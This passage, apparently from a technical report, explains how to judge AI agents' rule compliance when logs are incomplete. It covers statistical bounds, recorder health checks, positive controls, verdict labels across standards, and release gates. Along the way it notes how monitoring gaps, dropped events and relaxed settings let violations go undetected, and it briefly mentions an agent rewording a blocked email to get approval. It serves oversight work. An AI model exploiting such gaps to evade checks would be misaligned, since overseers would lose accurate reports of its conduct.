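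For a safety checker, n is the number of runs the checker observed. If an agent completed 1,000 runs and the checker observed 300 without finding a violation, the limit is 1%. An operator who used 1,000 would report 0.3%, less than a third of the limit the evidence supports. A run also counts toward n only if the rule being checked applies to it. If only 40 of the 300 observed runs included a large refund, the limit for the refund rule is 3/40, or 7.5%.

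The simple rule also assumes that the checker never misses a violation it can see. If the checker's sensitivity is 0.9, 300 runs give about as much evidence as 270 runs with a perfect checker, so the limit rises from 1% to 1.1%.

To apply the limit to all 1,000 runs, the operator must assume that the 300 observed runs are like a random sample of them. A recorder that captures only office hours does not provide such a sample if the agent behaves differently at night. If the operator assumes nothing about the other 700 runs, all of them could contain violations, so the true rate could be as high as 70%.

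Repeated attempts at the same task can also make a sample look larger than it is, because an agent that handles a task correctly once will often do so again. Huang's limit of 2.6% for the rule that the telecom agent never broke is therefore based on the 114 tasks (3/114) rather than the 456 attempts (3/456).

An operator with evidence from earlier agents may want to include it in the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting such knowledge into a prior, a statement of how plausible each violation rate was before the new data. One way is to treat the prior as imaginary earlier runs. If experience with similar agents counts as two violations in 100 runs, 300 clean runs bring the estimate to two in 400, or 0.5%.

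Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 300 runs with no violations, one standard prior, equivalent to adding one violation in two runs to the data, gives 1/302, or 0.33%. Another, equivalent to adding half a violation in one run, gives 0.17%. The paper also warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when used in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule of three, likewise finds that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose 300 runs show no violation of any of five safety rules. Adding the five limits of 1% gives 5%, but the limit for breaking at least one rule is still 1%, because none of the 300 runs broke any of them.

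The rule of three also applies to false alarms. *The First Positive* uses it for a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 results, which gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. But the probability that a positive result was correct could still be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%. When what a test looks for is rare enough, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

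### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and counts

All of these calculations depend on coverage, so an operator needs a way to check whether the recorder was working. The table lists four tests.

| Test | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The recorder sends a signal at fixed intervals, even when nothing happens | Lost events while the signal continues; outages shorter than the interval |
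| Sequence numbers | The source numbers its events, and the checker looks for jumps | Events the source never numbered; losses at the end of the log |
| Count reconciliation | The checker compares the number of recorded events with an independent total | Events missing from both; a duplicate that offsets a loss |
| Positive control | The operator plants a known violation and confirms that the checker flags it | Violations of other kinds, or outages between controls |

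A heartbeat distinguishes a quiet agent from a dead recorder. If the recorder sends one every minute, five minutes without any signal means something has failed. A heartbeat is less useful if it comes from a part of the program that does not handle events. In FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, the alarm process was running but frozen, with new data piled up behind one event. A separate heartbeat could have continued through the failure, but one that had to pass through the same queue as the alarms would have stopped.

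Heartbeats can also reveal events missing from the end of a log, which sequence numbers alone cannot do. If each heartbeat includes the latest sequence number issued, and the last one reports 57 but the log ends at event 55, then events 56 and 57 are missing.

Counts can reveal when a working recorder discards events by design. Assay's *Agent Observability Fidelity Findings Summary (2026-05)* (2026) gives an example from OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry groups events into spans, each covering one operation, and by default a span keeps at most 128 events. If an agent's run produces 200 events in one span, 72 of them are lost even though nothing has crashed, and those could include an unapproved refund.

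Assay's test compares the number of events requested with the number observed. It labels a shortfall "clipped" if a known limit explains it, and "drift" otherwise. Under Assay's rules, someone must investigate drift before using the sample for claims about speed or about what did not happen. A clipped sample also needs care, because an operator who knows why 72 events are missing can tell which setting to change but still doesn't know what those events were.

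Assay developed this test after finding that a recorder can look fast because it has stopped keeping the data. A recorder that fails this way would score well on a benchmark that measures only running time. The release gate in *Silent Success* similarly looked fast because it had skipped its work.

The study also compares the actions listed in an agent's trace with the effects a separate recorder measures in the operating system. This can expose a file change that the trace omits. If both records carry the same tool-call ID, the comparison can support a claim that the records conflict on that call. If only their times or order match, Assay treats the result as a clue. A conflict does not show that the agent was malicious or broke a rule.

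Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Assay uses six synthetic scenarios and tests only one, a harmless file read, with real recording. In that run, the operating-system record was complete, its buffer dropped nothing, and the two records matched. The run also exposed a fault in how the recorder set up its sessions, which was then fixed. The study shows that the comparison can work, but does not estimate how often real agent records lose events.

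### Measuring how auditable an agent is

Very different gaps can produce the same coverage figure. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines several measures that separate missing events from missing details. The examples apply these measures to an imaginary run of the refund agent.

| Measure | What it counts | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions that appear in the record | 8 of 10 actions, or 80% |
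| Record fidelity | Needed fields that survive, averaged over recorded actions | 3 of 4 fields for each action, or 75% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases of the run that appear in the record | 4 of 5 phases, or 80% |
| Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases | One missing phase with 6 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Machine-checkable rules that the record can decide | 3 of 5 rules, or 60% |

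The first two measures can differ greatly. A log that records every refund but no amounts has full action coverage, yet a checker cannot use it to find refunds above $500. Nian and colleagues prove a simple version of this point. If none of the relevant records contains a field that a rule needs, the rule is "undecidable", their term for "not observable", however many events the log holds.

The paper's definition can be stricter than necessary. If every refund in a complete log is below $500, a checker can mark the refund rule "not applicable" without knowing the approver's name. Under the paper's definition, the missing field would make the rule undecidable.

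Phases matter because they can change the meaning of an action. In one example in the paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets approval for a second attempt. A log with only the final email cannot show whether the agent was never blocked or found a way around the block. Gap burden adds information because a missing phase could be one step or a thousand.

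Even phase coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that the recorder missed. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software could write a marker when it enters a phase and another when it leaves, but they regard the problem as open. An entry marker without an exit marker would show that the phase was interrupted. If both were missing, the operator would still need other evidence that the phase had begun.

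Nian and colleagues define the relevant actions by what really happened in the run, so an auditor needs a count from outside the log, as with Brömme's mandatory-event coverage. The paper sets action coverage to 100% for runs with no relevant actions, and policy decidability to 100% when no policies are specified. These conventions keep the formulas defined, but a dashboard that shows only the percentage, rather than "0 of 0", could make an empty check look like a perfect one.

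As evidence that poor auditability is common, the paper cites a code scan of six open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which 44% were classed as critical and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This evidence is indirect, and Nian and colleagues present it that way, since a security flaw is different from a missing log entry. Scanner findings can also be wrong. When the researchers used a later version of the same scanner on another agent platform, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

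The evidence that better recording is practical is more direct. The researchers tested a program that intercepts each tool call, applies a policy, and writes a signed record before the call can proceed. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the rule of three, its miss rate on attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 6%. The test gives no upper limit on the miss rate for attacks that the hand-picked set does not represent.

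Another experiment tested what auditors can recover after logs are lost. The researchers embedded a faint statistical signal in each agent's text, which someone with the key could use to identify who wrote each part. With four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text fragments correctly across the tested arrangements. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level accuracy was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal can help identify who wrote a passage, but it cannot show whether a supervisor approved a refund.

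All three tools come from the researchers' own group, which has not yet used them together to audit a deployed agent from start to finish.

### Positive controls

A positive control, which is a deliberately planted violation, can test the recorder and the checker together. For the refund agent, the operator could send an unapproved $820 refund to a test account through the real refund tool, then see whether the checker reports a violation. If the operator instead writes the fake refund straight into the log, a correct alarm shows that the checker works but not whether the recorder does.

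A control must also pass through the part that may be broken. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* describes an agent that ran a control search and then wrongly reported that an event had never happened. The control succeeded because it did not use the faulty filter.

The essay demonstrates a better control on four short records. A search for "alpha" in one channel on 3 January correctly finds nothing. The control searches for "beta" with the same channel and date, and must return the one matching record. The author fixed the expected answers in advance, then planted eight faults in copies of the program to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests had to catch a checker that wrongly rejected a true zero as well as one that missed results. A passing control still doesn't show that the operator searched the right collection of records.

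Controls can also supply a number for the formula. If the operator plants 30 violations along the whole path and the checker flags all of them, then by the rule of three, the chance of missing one is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. This bounds 1 − cs, because either a recording failure or a checking failure can leave a planted violation unflagged. If an agent breaks the rule in 2% of runs, the probability that a run contains a violation when the checker is silent is then at most about 0.2%.

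This result holds only for violations that resemble the planted ones. Thirty refunds through the refund tool don't test whether the checker would detect violations involving store credit or a second bank account. Thirty controls run on quiet mornings can miss a recorder that fails when the server is busy, so the operator should spread them over random times. The checker must not be able to recognise the controls, and the operator should list them separately so that they can be subtracted from the violation totals afterwards.

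### Testing whether each refusal works

A checker usually has many separate reasons to reject a record, and a few positive controls may exercise only some of them. Hill measured this in his verifier for bundles of evidence files by using mutation testing. He counted 112 statements in its source code that each add a named reason for refusing a bundle. A script deleted one statement at a time and then looked for any sign that somebody would notice:

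- The ordinary test suite might fail.
- A valid bundle might no longer pass.
- One of 16 deliberately altered bundles might no longer be refused.

If nothing changed, the deletion had "survived", so the refusal could have been broken without anyone finding out. In the refund contract, an operator could delete the line that compares the refund log with the bank statement. If all tests still pass, none of them includes a refund missing from the log.

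Hill's tests caught 37 of the 112 deletions, or 33%. The 16 altered bundles, which he had made to show that the verifier could refuse, caught only ten when he scored them on their own. They could have caught at most 16, because a bundle refused for one reason can reveal only the deletion of that reason, and a bundle refused for several is still refused after any single deletion.

Hill then fixed the four faults he had found by hand and added an altered bundle for each. The fixes introduced seven new refusal statements, and the score moved from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. The tests caught no additional deletions among the original 112. Adding 75 tests aimed at the refusals whose deletion had been missed raised the score to 112 of 119, or 94%. After further work, the tests caught all 143 deletions in a larger version of the verifier, not counting three statements that Hill judged unreachable.

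| Stage | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 37 of 112 | 33% |
| After fixing four known faults | 39 of 119 | 33% |
| After adding 75 tests for surviving refusals | 112 of 119 | 94% |
| After covering the remaining refusals | 143 of 143 | 100% |

Hill acknowledges that the comparison favours the 75 tests. He designed each one to fail when a particular refusal was removed, which is what the score measures, and the 75 tests took more work than the four fixes. The result still shows that repairing known faults can leave most of a checker's other refusals untested. The score also fell whenever new refusals were added without tests, so Hill now runs the measurement automatically and blocks changes that bring it below 99%. One full run of 143 deletions took less than six minutes.

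The measurement needed its own controls. The script once reported that the tests had caught all 119 deletions, because two tests were already failing before it deleted anything and it counted any failure as a caught deletion. It now stops unless every test passes on the unmodified verifier. An earlier script reported that the verifier had refused all 16 altered bundles when the verifier had not started, because the script counted any error as a refusal. Running a valid bundle alongside the altered ones exposes this mistake, since a verifier that cannot start will fail on the valid bundle too.

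The expected number of refusals also has to be fixed in advance. Hill showed that moving four refusals into one shared function reduced the count from 146 to 143 without changing what the verifier did. One deletion would then disable all four, and a single test could catch the deletion. The script now stops if the count differs from the declared number.

These results come from one verifier, whose author also designed the measurement. A perfect score doesn't cover refusals that are missing from the code. While the verifier was scoring 143 of 143, an outside auditor found another bundle that it wrongly accepted. The code had no statement to refuse that kind of bundle, so the script had nothing to delete.

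## Verdict labels, totals and release decisions

Even when a checker correctly returns "not observable", a later step can turn the verdict into a pass. The results file may have no label for it, the summary may drop it from the total, or the release gate may accept it. The standard result formats used in several fields differ in how much of this information they keep.

### Labels in four standards and in auditing

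XCCDF is a format for checking a computer's security settings against a list of rules, such as a minimum password length. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (September 2011, superseded by an update by Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) defines nine possible results for a rule. Three of them, "pass", "fail" and "notapplicable", match verdicts in the refund example, but none of the nine is specific to missing evidence. The result is "error" both when a tool lacks the privileges to read the settings it needs and when it crashes halfway through the evaluation, so an operator who sees that label can't tell whether to rerun the tool or give it more access. XCCDF also has "unknown", for example when the tool cannot interpret the checking engine's output, and "notchecked", when the engine never evaluated the rule.

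SARIF is a format for the results of static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. OASIS, which publishes the standard, describes it as a way to combine the results of many tools. Each result has a "kind", and the copy of the schema on Hugging Face allows six: pass, fail, open, review, notApplicable and informational. "Open" means the tool evaluated the rule but had too little information to decide, so it corresponds to "not observable". "Review" means a person has to decide. SARIF records crashes in a separate field, which shows whether the tool's run finished successfully. If a tool omits the kind, the default is "fail", so a forgotten label cannot create a pass.

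A separate SARIF field, the level, gives the severity of a problem. According to a software library's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2021), the level "error" means the tool evaluated the rule and found a serious problem. In XCCDF, the same word means the evaluation did not finish. Anyone who merges results from both formats has to translate the word first.

The level can also hide undecided results. It defaults to "none" for any kind other than "fail", so a dashboard that lists only warnings and errors will omit every "open" result. Converting the results to another format can lose more information. GitLab's *SARIF "kind" not handled*, a report about a converter that ignored the kind, proposes treating "open" and "review" like "fail" and recording nothing for "pass", "informational" and "notApplicable". This cautious approach prevents undecided results from becoming passes, but readers of the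 converted file could not tell an undecided rule from a violation, or a rule that passed from one that never applied.

TTCN-3 is a language for testing communication protocols, in which a tester exchanges messages with a device and judges the replies. In an example from ETSI (2021), the European body that publishes the language, the tester waits for a message while a timer runs. The expected message gives "pass" and any other message gives "fail". If the timer runs out, the verdict is "inconc", short for inconclusive. When a later message fails to arrive, the tester requests a repeat and waits once more before recording "inconc". The retry adds only one request and one wait, and it can rule out a single lost message as the cause.

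A TTCN-3 test stops with an error if the tester is completely blocked, meaning that no timer is running and its queues hold only messages it cannot match. When a test sets several verdicts in turn, the verdict can only get worse, so "inconc" replaces "pass", and "fail" replaces either. The refund contract uses the same order, ranking a proven violation above missing evidence and missing evidence above a pass.

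SPDX, a format for listing a program's components and their licences, records facts instead of verdicts but has the same ambiguity to resolve. SPDX's *Individual* allows the value NONE only if there is sufficient evidence that nothing belongs in the field. NOASSERTION means that no claim is made either way. In the refund log, the approval field could hold NONE if somebody had searched a complete approval log and found nothing, and NOASSERTION if the approval channel was disconnected. A database null would not distinguish the two cases.

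NOASSERTION covers several reasons for missing information. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a beta text, lists three for a licence. The person who prepared the inventory may have tried to determine the licence and failed, may not have tried, or may have withheld the information on purpose. These reasons call for different responses, but the label doesn't show which reason applies.

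An empty field is worse, because its meaning depends on whose definitions the reader uses. SPDX 2.3 gives a missing "concluded licence" the same meaning as NOASSERTION. In the 3.0 beta text, OMG defines NOASSERTION as a "known unknown", but says readers can assume nothing from a missing entry. In CAST's *What does “NOASSERTION Undefined" imply?*, a help page for a commercial scanner, a blank means that the scanner found no licence, and NOASSERTION means that it found one it couldn't identify. If nobody had looked for a licence and the field was left blank, someone reading the SPDX 2.3 inventory by CAST's definitions would conclude that there was no licence.

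Version 3.0.1 of the format (SPDX, 2024) adds a label for whole lists. An inventory's author can mark a relationship, such as the components a program depends on, as complete, incomplete, or having no assertion about completeness. A refund log could use the same label, though "complete" would still need support from a source such as the bank statement.

Under ISA 705, an international auditing standard, financial auditors disclaim an opinion on a company's accounts, meaning they decline to give one, if they cannot obtain enough suitable evidence and the errors they might have missed could be both material and pervasive. Material errors are large enough to affect readers' decisions, and pervasive errors are, roughly, spread through the accounts or fundamental to understanding them. If the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the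 accounts except for a named part. The auditor gives an adverse opinion when there is enough suitable evidence and it shows material and pervasive errors.

A disclaimer has to come with its reasons, and the auditor must still describe any other problems that would have changed the opinion. If managers withhold evidence, ISA 705 also requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction and, if they refuse, to report this to the people who oversee them. If the missing evidence could conceal material and pervasive errors, the auditor resigns where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Managers therefore cannot get a clean opinion by withholding important records, whereas the release gate in *Silent Success* gave a clean result to a build whose checks had not run.

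| Standard | Verdicts with their own label | Verdicts it merges or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| XCCDF | Pass, violation, not applicable | "Error" covers both missing evidence and a checker that failed |
| SARIF | Pass, violation, not observable, not applicable | Checker errors appear in the record of the tool's run, not as a kind of result |
| TTCN-3 | Pass, violation, not observable, checker error | No label for "not applicable" |
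| SPDX | None, since it records facts; NOASSERTION is the closest to "not observable" | NOASSERTION covers failed attempts, no attempt and withheld information |
| ISA 705 | Pass (unmodified opinion), violation (adverse), not observable (disclaimer) | A qualified opinion can rest on a limited error or on a limited lack of evidence |

None of the five formats has a separate result label for each verdict in the refund example, although SARIF comes close if the reader also looks at the record of the run. An operator who must use one of them can put the missing distinction in a comment or an extra field, but has to make sure that later programs preserve it.

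### How XCCDF scores a rule that nobody checked

XCCDF turns its nine results into a score. In the default method, each rule that counts gets a score from 0 to 100, and the final score is a weighted average. An undecided rule's label determines whether the rule lowers the average or is left out of it.

| Result | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The system met the rule | Counts as a pass |
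| fixed | The system failed, and then someone or something repaired it | Counts as a pass |
| fail | The system did not meet the rule | Counts against the system |
| error | The engine could not complete the evaluation | Same as a fail |
| unknown | The tool hit a problem and does not know the result | Same as a fail |
| notchecked | The engine did not evaluate the rule | Left out |
| notapplicable | The rule does not apply to this system | Left out |
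| notselected | Nobody selected the rule for this assessment | Left out |
| informational | The check only gathers information | Left out |

Suppose a checklist has 100 equally weighted rules in one group, and a computer passes 70 and fails 5, with 25 undecided. The same computer scores 70 if the 25 are labelled "unknown", but 93.3 (70 out of 75) if they are labelled "notchecked".

The difference also arises within a single rule. A rule about network settings might give one result for each of a firewall's three interfaces. If two of them pass, the rule scores 66.7 when the third result is "unknown" and 100 when it is "notchecked".

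A rule can be marked "notchecked" by accident. NIST requires this result when the tool cannot load any of the code for the check, so a broken link to a file removes the rule from the score. An error in a profile, which adapts a checklist to one organisation, can have the same effect. In one of the specification's examples, a profile points to a nonexistent variant of a check. The rule stays selected but has no check, so its result would be "notchecked".

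XCCDF's optional "absolute" method is stricter, as it gives 1 if every applicable rule passes and 0 otherwise. It compares the total weight of the rules that passed with the maximum possible total, and returns 1 if they are equal. If the tool checked nothing, both totals are zero, so a program that followed the text literally would return a perfect score. The default method would divide zero by zero, and the tool's developer would have to decide what to print. A score from either method therefore needs the number of evaluated rules beside it. NIST also warns that scores from a simpler method, which adds up weights, may not be comparable across systems because the maximum can vary.

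### Working out one total

The same numbers could apply to a month of the refund agent's runs, 100 of which included or may have included a refund above $500. The checker returned 70 passes, 5 violations and 25 "not observable" verdicts. The approval channel was disconnected in 15 of the "not observable" runs, and the refund amount was missing in the other 10.

Let P be the number of passes, V the number of violations and U the number of undecided runs. A run with a checker error also counts toward U until somebody reruns the checker.

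| Figure | Calculation | What it assumes about the undecided runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible pass rate | P / (P + V + U) = 70% | The agent broke the rule in all 25 |
| Highest possible pass rate | (P + U) / (P + V + U) = 95% | The agent kept the rule in all 25 |
| Pass rate among decided runs | P / (P + V) = 93.3% | Nothing, if it describes only the 75 decided runs |
| Coverage | (P + V) / (P + V + U) = 75% | Nothing |

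The 70% is also the share of runs that the evidence shows to be compliant, and in that sense it involves no assumption. An operator would get 95% by counting every run without an alarm as a pass.

The 93.3% is accurate for the decided runs, but people are likely to read it as an estimate for the whole month. That estimate is right only if the agent complied equally often in the undecided runs, or in about 23 of the 25. This might be reasonable to assume if a random network fault had disconnected the channel, but not if one fault both lost the records and let refunds through, as with the overloaded server described earlier.

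The range from 70% to 95% covers the pass rates that are possible given the missing records. It is certain to include the true rate for these 100 runs as long as the 75 verdicts are right and the rule applied to all 100 runs. This differs from a confidence interval, which accounts for chance in sampling. If the 75 decided runs were a random sample of the agent's behaviour, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) for its long-run pass rate would be about 85% to 97%. The upper end exceeds 95% because the interval describes the agent's behaviour in general, and these runs may by chance have included more violations than usual.

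More data narrows the confidence interval but not the range. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the confidence interval would shrink to between 92.7% and 93.9%, but the range would still be 70% to 95% because a quarter of the runs would still be undecided. An operator who reported only the confidence interval would appear to know the pass rate to within about a percentage point. To combine both kinds of uncertainty, the operator can take the lower confidence limit for 70 passes in 100 and the upper limit for 95 in 100, which gives roughly 60% to 98%.

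Better evidence narrows the range. Suppose the bank statement shows that the ten refunds with missing amounts were all below $500. The rule did not apply to those runs, so the operator excludes them from the total. That leaves 90 runs, with 70 passes, 5 violations and 15 undecided, and the range is now 77.8% (70 of 90) to 94.4% (85 of 90). The upper limit fell even though the operator found no new violations, because it had previously counted those ten runs as passes.

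The range also shows when two agents cannot be ranked. Suppose a second agent has 80 passes, 12 violations and 8 undecided runs. Its pass rate among decided runs is 87.0%, lower than the first agent's 93.3%. But its range of 80% to 88% lies inside the first agent's original range of 70% to 95%, so either agent could be better. An operator who compared only the decided runs would choose the first agent, which has three times as many undecided runs.

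A threshold can be tested against the range in the same way. If the operator requires a pass rate of at least 60%, the first agent meets it whatever happened in the undecided runs. It cannot meet a requirement of 96%. Whether it meets a requirement of 90% depends on the missing records, so that result is also "not observable". If the operator tolerates no violations, the agent fails because of its five proven violations, and the range isn't needed.

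### Blocking, holding and warning

A gate must do something when a verdict is "not observable", even if nobody has decided what it should do. An operator can choose among three responses.

| Response | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Block until the evidence exists | Nobody gains by losing a record | A broken recorder stops harmless work |
| Hold for a person to review | The reviewer can look for other evidence, such as phone records | Reviews take time, and a hurried reviewer may approve everything |
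| Proceed with a warning | Work continues | A violation may go through, and people may ignore the warning |

The repaired gate in *Silent Success* blocks. Amazon CloudWatch, which raises alarms when measurements from cloud software cross a limit, leaves the choice to its users and offers four settings for missing data:

- **"Missing"**, the default, moves the alarm to a third state called INSUFFICIENT_DATA when all the recent data points are absent.
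- **"Breaching"** counts a missing data point as over the limit.
- **"Not breaching"** counts a missing data point as within the limit.
- **"Ignore"** keeps the alarm in its current state.

Amazon's documentation recommends matching the missing-data setting to the measurement. A server reports its processor load continuously, so a gap suggests trouble, and "breaching" makes sense. A count of rejected requests may produce data only when the service rejects one, so a gap normally means that no requests were rejected, and "not breaching" avoids false alarms. But a broken reporter also produces no data, so an operator who uses "not breaching" should set a separate alarm on a heartbeat from the reporter.

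"Ignore" can be useful for short gaps but is risky for long ones. If the last measurement before an outage was normal, the alarm stays in its OK state until new data arrives, much as the pens in FirstEnergy's control room kept drawing the last valid value. The default is more informative because it moves the alarm to a third state, INSUFFICIENT_DATA, but CloudWatch sends a notification of that change only if the user has set one up.

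For the refund agent, a rough calculation can help an operator decide whether to hold a refund or let it proceed. Suppose a review costs $10 in staff time and always catches an improper refund before the money leaves. The review is worth doing if the probability of a violation times the refund amount exceeds $10. At the agent's usual violation rate of 2%, an $820 refund has an expected loss of $16.40, so it is worth reviewing. In the earlier example, where the same fault let violations through and stopped the recorder, 18% of the runs with lost records contained a violation. At that rate, the expected loss on the same refund is $147.60, nine times what an operator would estimate using the usual 2%.

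This calculation only works for losses that can be measured in money and repaid. If the agent could delete customer records or change a patient's medication, the operator should block the action when evidence is missing, because a later review could not undo the harm. Timing also matters, because a gate that runs before the refund can hold it for an hour with little harm, while a checker that reads the log the next morning can only affect whether the refund is investigated.

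### Do unknown verdicts cause more trouble than they prevent?

Engineers have practical reasons to dislike a third verdict of "not observable". If every such verdict blocks a release, an outage in one logging service can stop a company from shipping any repair, including the one that would fix the logging service. A team in that position will soon look for a way to bypass the check.

This is a good argument against blocking in every case, but it doesn't justify calling the gap a pass. An operator can let a release proceed with the verdict "not observable" still in the report. The strictness of the gate should depend on the potential harm. A missing test of the refund agent's greeting could produce a warning, while a missing test of its spending limit should stop the release. For an urgent repair, a named manager could authorise an exception that expires after a few days.

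Reviewers may also stop reading a label that they see all the time. A GitHub feature request for Tern, a tool that lists the software inside container images, proposed shortening the tool's output documents by leaving out the field for a package's concluded licence, which it described as "99.99% NOASSERTION". Nobody offers a measurement to support that figure, but the complaint is believable because a field that nearly always has the same value gives the reader almost no information about any particular package.

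Omitting the field loses no information under SPDX 2.3, which gives a blank the same meaning as NOASSERTION. Under the 3.0 beta text, readers can assume nothing from a blank, so omitting the field would hide that the value is a known unknown. A single line at the top of the document saying that the tool does not determine concluded licences would be as short and would keep the information.

Reason codes can reduce the reading in a similar way. The refund agent's 25 undecided runs have two causes, so somebody has to reconnect one channel and somebody has to find out why the log is losing amounts. Nobody has to read 25 separate warnings. A code also allows the operator to give each cause an owner and a deadline:

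| Reason code | Owner | Deadline | Until it is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval channel disconnected | Team that runs the recorder | 1 day | Hold refunds above $500 |
| Refund amount missing from log | Team that runs the refund tool | 2 days | Look up amounts on the bank statement |
| Possible approval by phone | The supervisor on duty | 2 days | Keep the run as "not observable" |
| No check exists for a new rule | Safety team | Next release | Print a warning in every report |

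If the supervisor doesn't answer by the deadline, the question should go to someone more senior. The run can stay "not observable" indefinitely, but it must not pass automatically. Reason codes also take work to maintain. If "other" becomes the most common code, the operator again has a single label that people ignore. CAST sends components marked NOASSERTION to manual review because they may be a licence risk, which is sensible for a few components but unworkable for thousands.

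The hardest objection to answer is that a third verdict encourages people to narrow the rule. A team with 25 undecided runs could rewrite the refund rule to cover only refunds with a recorded amount and a working approval channel. All 25 would become "not applicable", coverage would rise to 100%, and the pass rate would be 93.3%, with no sign that any runs had been undecided. In XCCDF, a team could get the same result by deselecting 25 rules it cannot check, because the score leaves out rules marked "notselected".

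Labels cannot prevent this, and a narrower rule is sometimes right. For example, a company that cannot record phone calls might forbid phone approvals, which changes what the agent may do as well as what the checker examines. The problem arises when an operator narrows the rule but leaves the claim in the report unchanged. The operator can make the change visible by keeping the old rule's version number and showing how many runs moved to "not applicable" under the new wording. A two-label system has the same weakness, but it is harder to notice because the undecided runs were never in the report.

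The incentives also depend on what follows each verdict. If a violation leads to an investigation and "not observable" leads to nothing, a team does better when its recorder fails. An operator can remove that advantage by investigating "not observable" verdicts on high-risk rules as seriously as violations.

### Why reports must disclose relaxed settings

A report can also mislead when every label is correct, if someone relaxed the checker's settings before it ran. Most working checkers have settings that allow this, such as exception lists, thresholds and automatic approvals, because a checker that stopped every suspicious action would be unusable. A reader might reasonably disagree with how these were set, but can't object to a setting they don't know about.

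Retire.js scans for JavaScript libraries with known vulnerabilities. It downloads its list of vulnerabilities, and the `--insecure` option turns off the check that the download comes from the genuine server. An attacker who controlled the connection could then send a list with entries removed, and the scanner would miss the vulnerabilities those entries described. The scanner's JSON and CycloneDX reports used to be identical whether the option was on or off, so someone who received a clean report could not tell which kind of scan had produced it.

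A developer of agent-monitoring software reported this to the project. The maintainer rejected the first version of the report because the option was an intended feature. The developer then described the problem as two different scans producing the same output, and the maintainer agreed to disclose the setting. Version 5.5.0 made part of the change and version 5.6.0 completed it. The option still works as before. The on-screen message is unchanged because the person reading it chose the option. The disclosure goes into the files, which other people may receive later.

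The same developer found a similar gap in Langfuse, a platform for recording and evaluating applications built on language models. Langfuse has its own agent, which can make some tool calls without human approval because of the tool's name, a list of exceptions or the user's role. The code that made these decisions logged nothing. Since version 4.18.0, the record of each tool call shows whether a person approved it, permission given for the conversation covered it, or a policy approved it automatically. The change did not alter which calls need approval.

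To draw the same distinction, the refund contract requires the approver's identity. If a log shows only "approved", the approval may have been automatic, so the verdict is "not observable".

Both projects accepted a request to disclose a setting without having to decide whether it was wise. That makes disclosure easy to ask for, though two successful requests by one developer don't show how other projects would respond. Anyone can repeat the test behind these requests by running a checker twice on the same input, with and without the relaxed setting, and comparing the reports. If the reports differ only in the time, a recipient can't tell which setting was used. Disclosure doesn't make the setting safe, and a recipient still has to read the disclosure and object to the setting.

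XCCDF has fields that record two common ways of relaxing a check. If an auditor changes a result by hand, the file must keep the old result, the new one, the time, the reason and the name of whoever authorised it. In NIST's example, an auditor changes a "fail" to a "pass" because the system used a stricter setting than the check could recognise. If someone changes which rules apply during an assessment, the results must refer to a record of those changes. These fields make changes traceable, but the score doesn't show them because a "pass" set by hand counts the same as any other.

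A monthly report on the refund agent could put the verdicts, the total and the settings in one place:

```
REFUND RULE, version 3              410 runs in March

pass                 70
violation             5
not observable       25    15 approval channel disconnected
                           10 refund amount missing
not applicable      310    298 no refund above $500
                           12 exempt (refunds to staff accounts)
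checker error         0

pass rate            between 70% and 95%
                     93.3% of decided runs, at 75% coverage

relaxed settings     staff accounts exempt since 12 March
                     2 verdicts changed by hand (reasons attached)
missing evidence     refunds above $500 held for review
```

Readers could easily miss the 12 exempt runs if the report gave only the total for "not applicable". Listing the exemption lets them ask who decided that staff accounts need no approval, and whether any of the 12 refunds was above $500.

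## Experiments on judging AI agents when evidence is missing

Several research groups ran experiments in 2026 on how checkers judge AI agents when evidence is missing, out of date or taken from the wrong source. In most of them, the researchers generated or altered the records, so they knew the right verdict and could count errors exactly. Such tests measure how a checker handles a planted fault, but not how often that fault occurs in ordinary logs.

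### When a deleted field becomes a violation

*AgentEval*, a preprint by Ruiqi Gao of Alibaba Cloud, includes a direct test of lost evidence. Three language models handled product returns in τ-bench's simulated shop, in 192 runs altogether. For each run, a checker compared the order status, the items returned and the refund method in the final record with the customer's request. It found that 187 runs met the request and five did not, and a separately written program agreed on every run.

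Gao then deleted the required fields from a copy of each record and ran the checker again. The agents' behaviour had not changed, but the checker now reported a failure for all 192 runs, and 187 of those verdicts were wrong. A second version of the checker first tested whether each record was complete, and it returned "unknown" for all 192.

The release gate in *Silent Success* made the opposite error. The wording of the test determines which error occurs. A test that checks whether the order's status is "returned" fails when the field is empty, while a test that searches for forbidden refunds passes when the log is empty because it finds none. Somebody will usually investigate false violations, but a checker that fails every run doesn't help find the five real failures.

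Gao's software identified the missing fields for the completeness test, which did not detect the loss itself. The experiment therefore shows that a checker can avoid the error if it is given this information. An operator would have to get it from sequence numbers, counts or a similar source.

In a further test, Gao hid the order status in a random half of the 192 records. Of the other 96 records, 92 were successes, so the success rate for all 192 could have been anything from 47.9% to 97.9%. The true rate was 97.4%.

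### Runs that more logging would not settle

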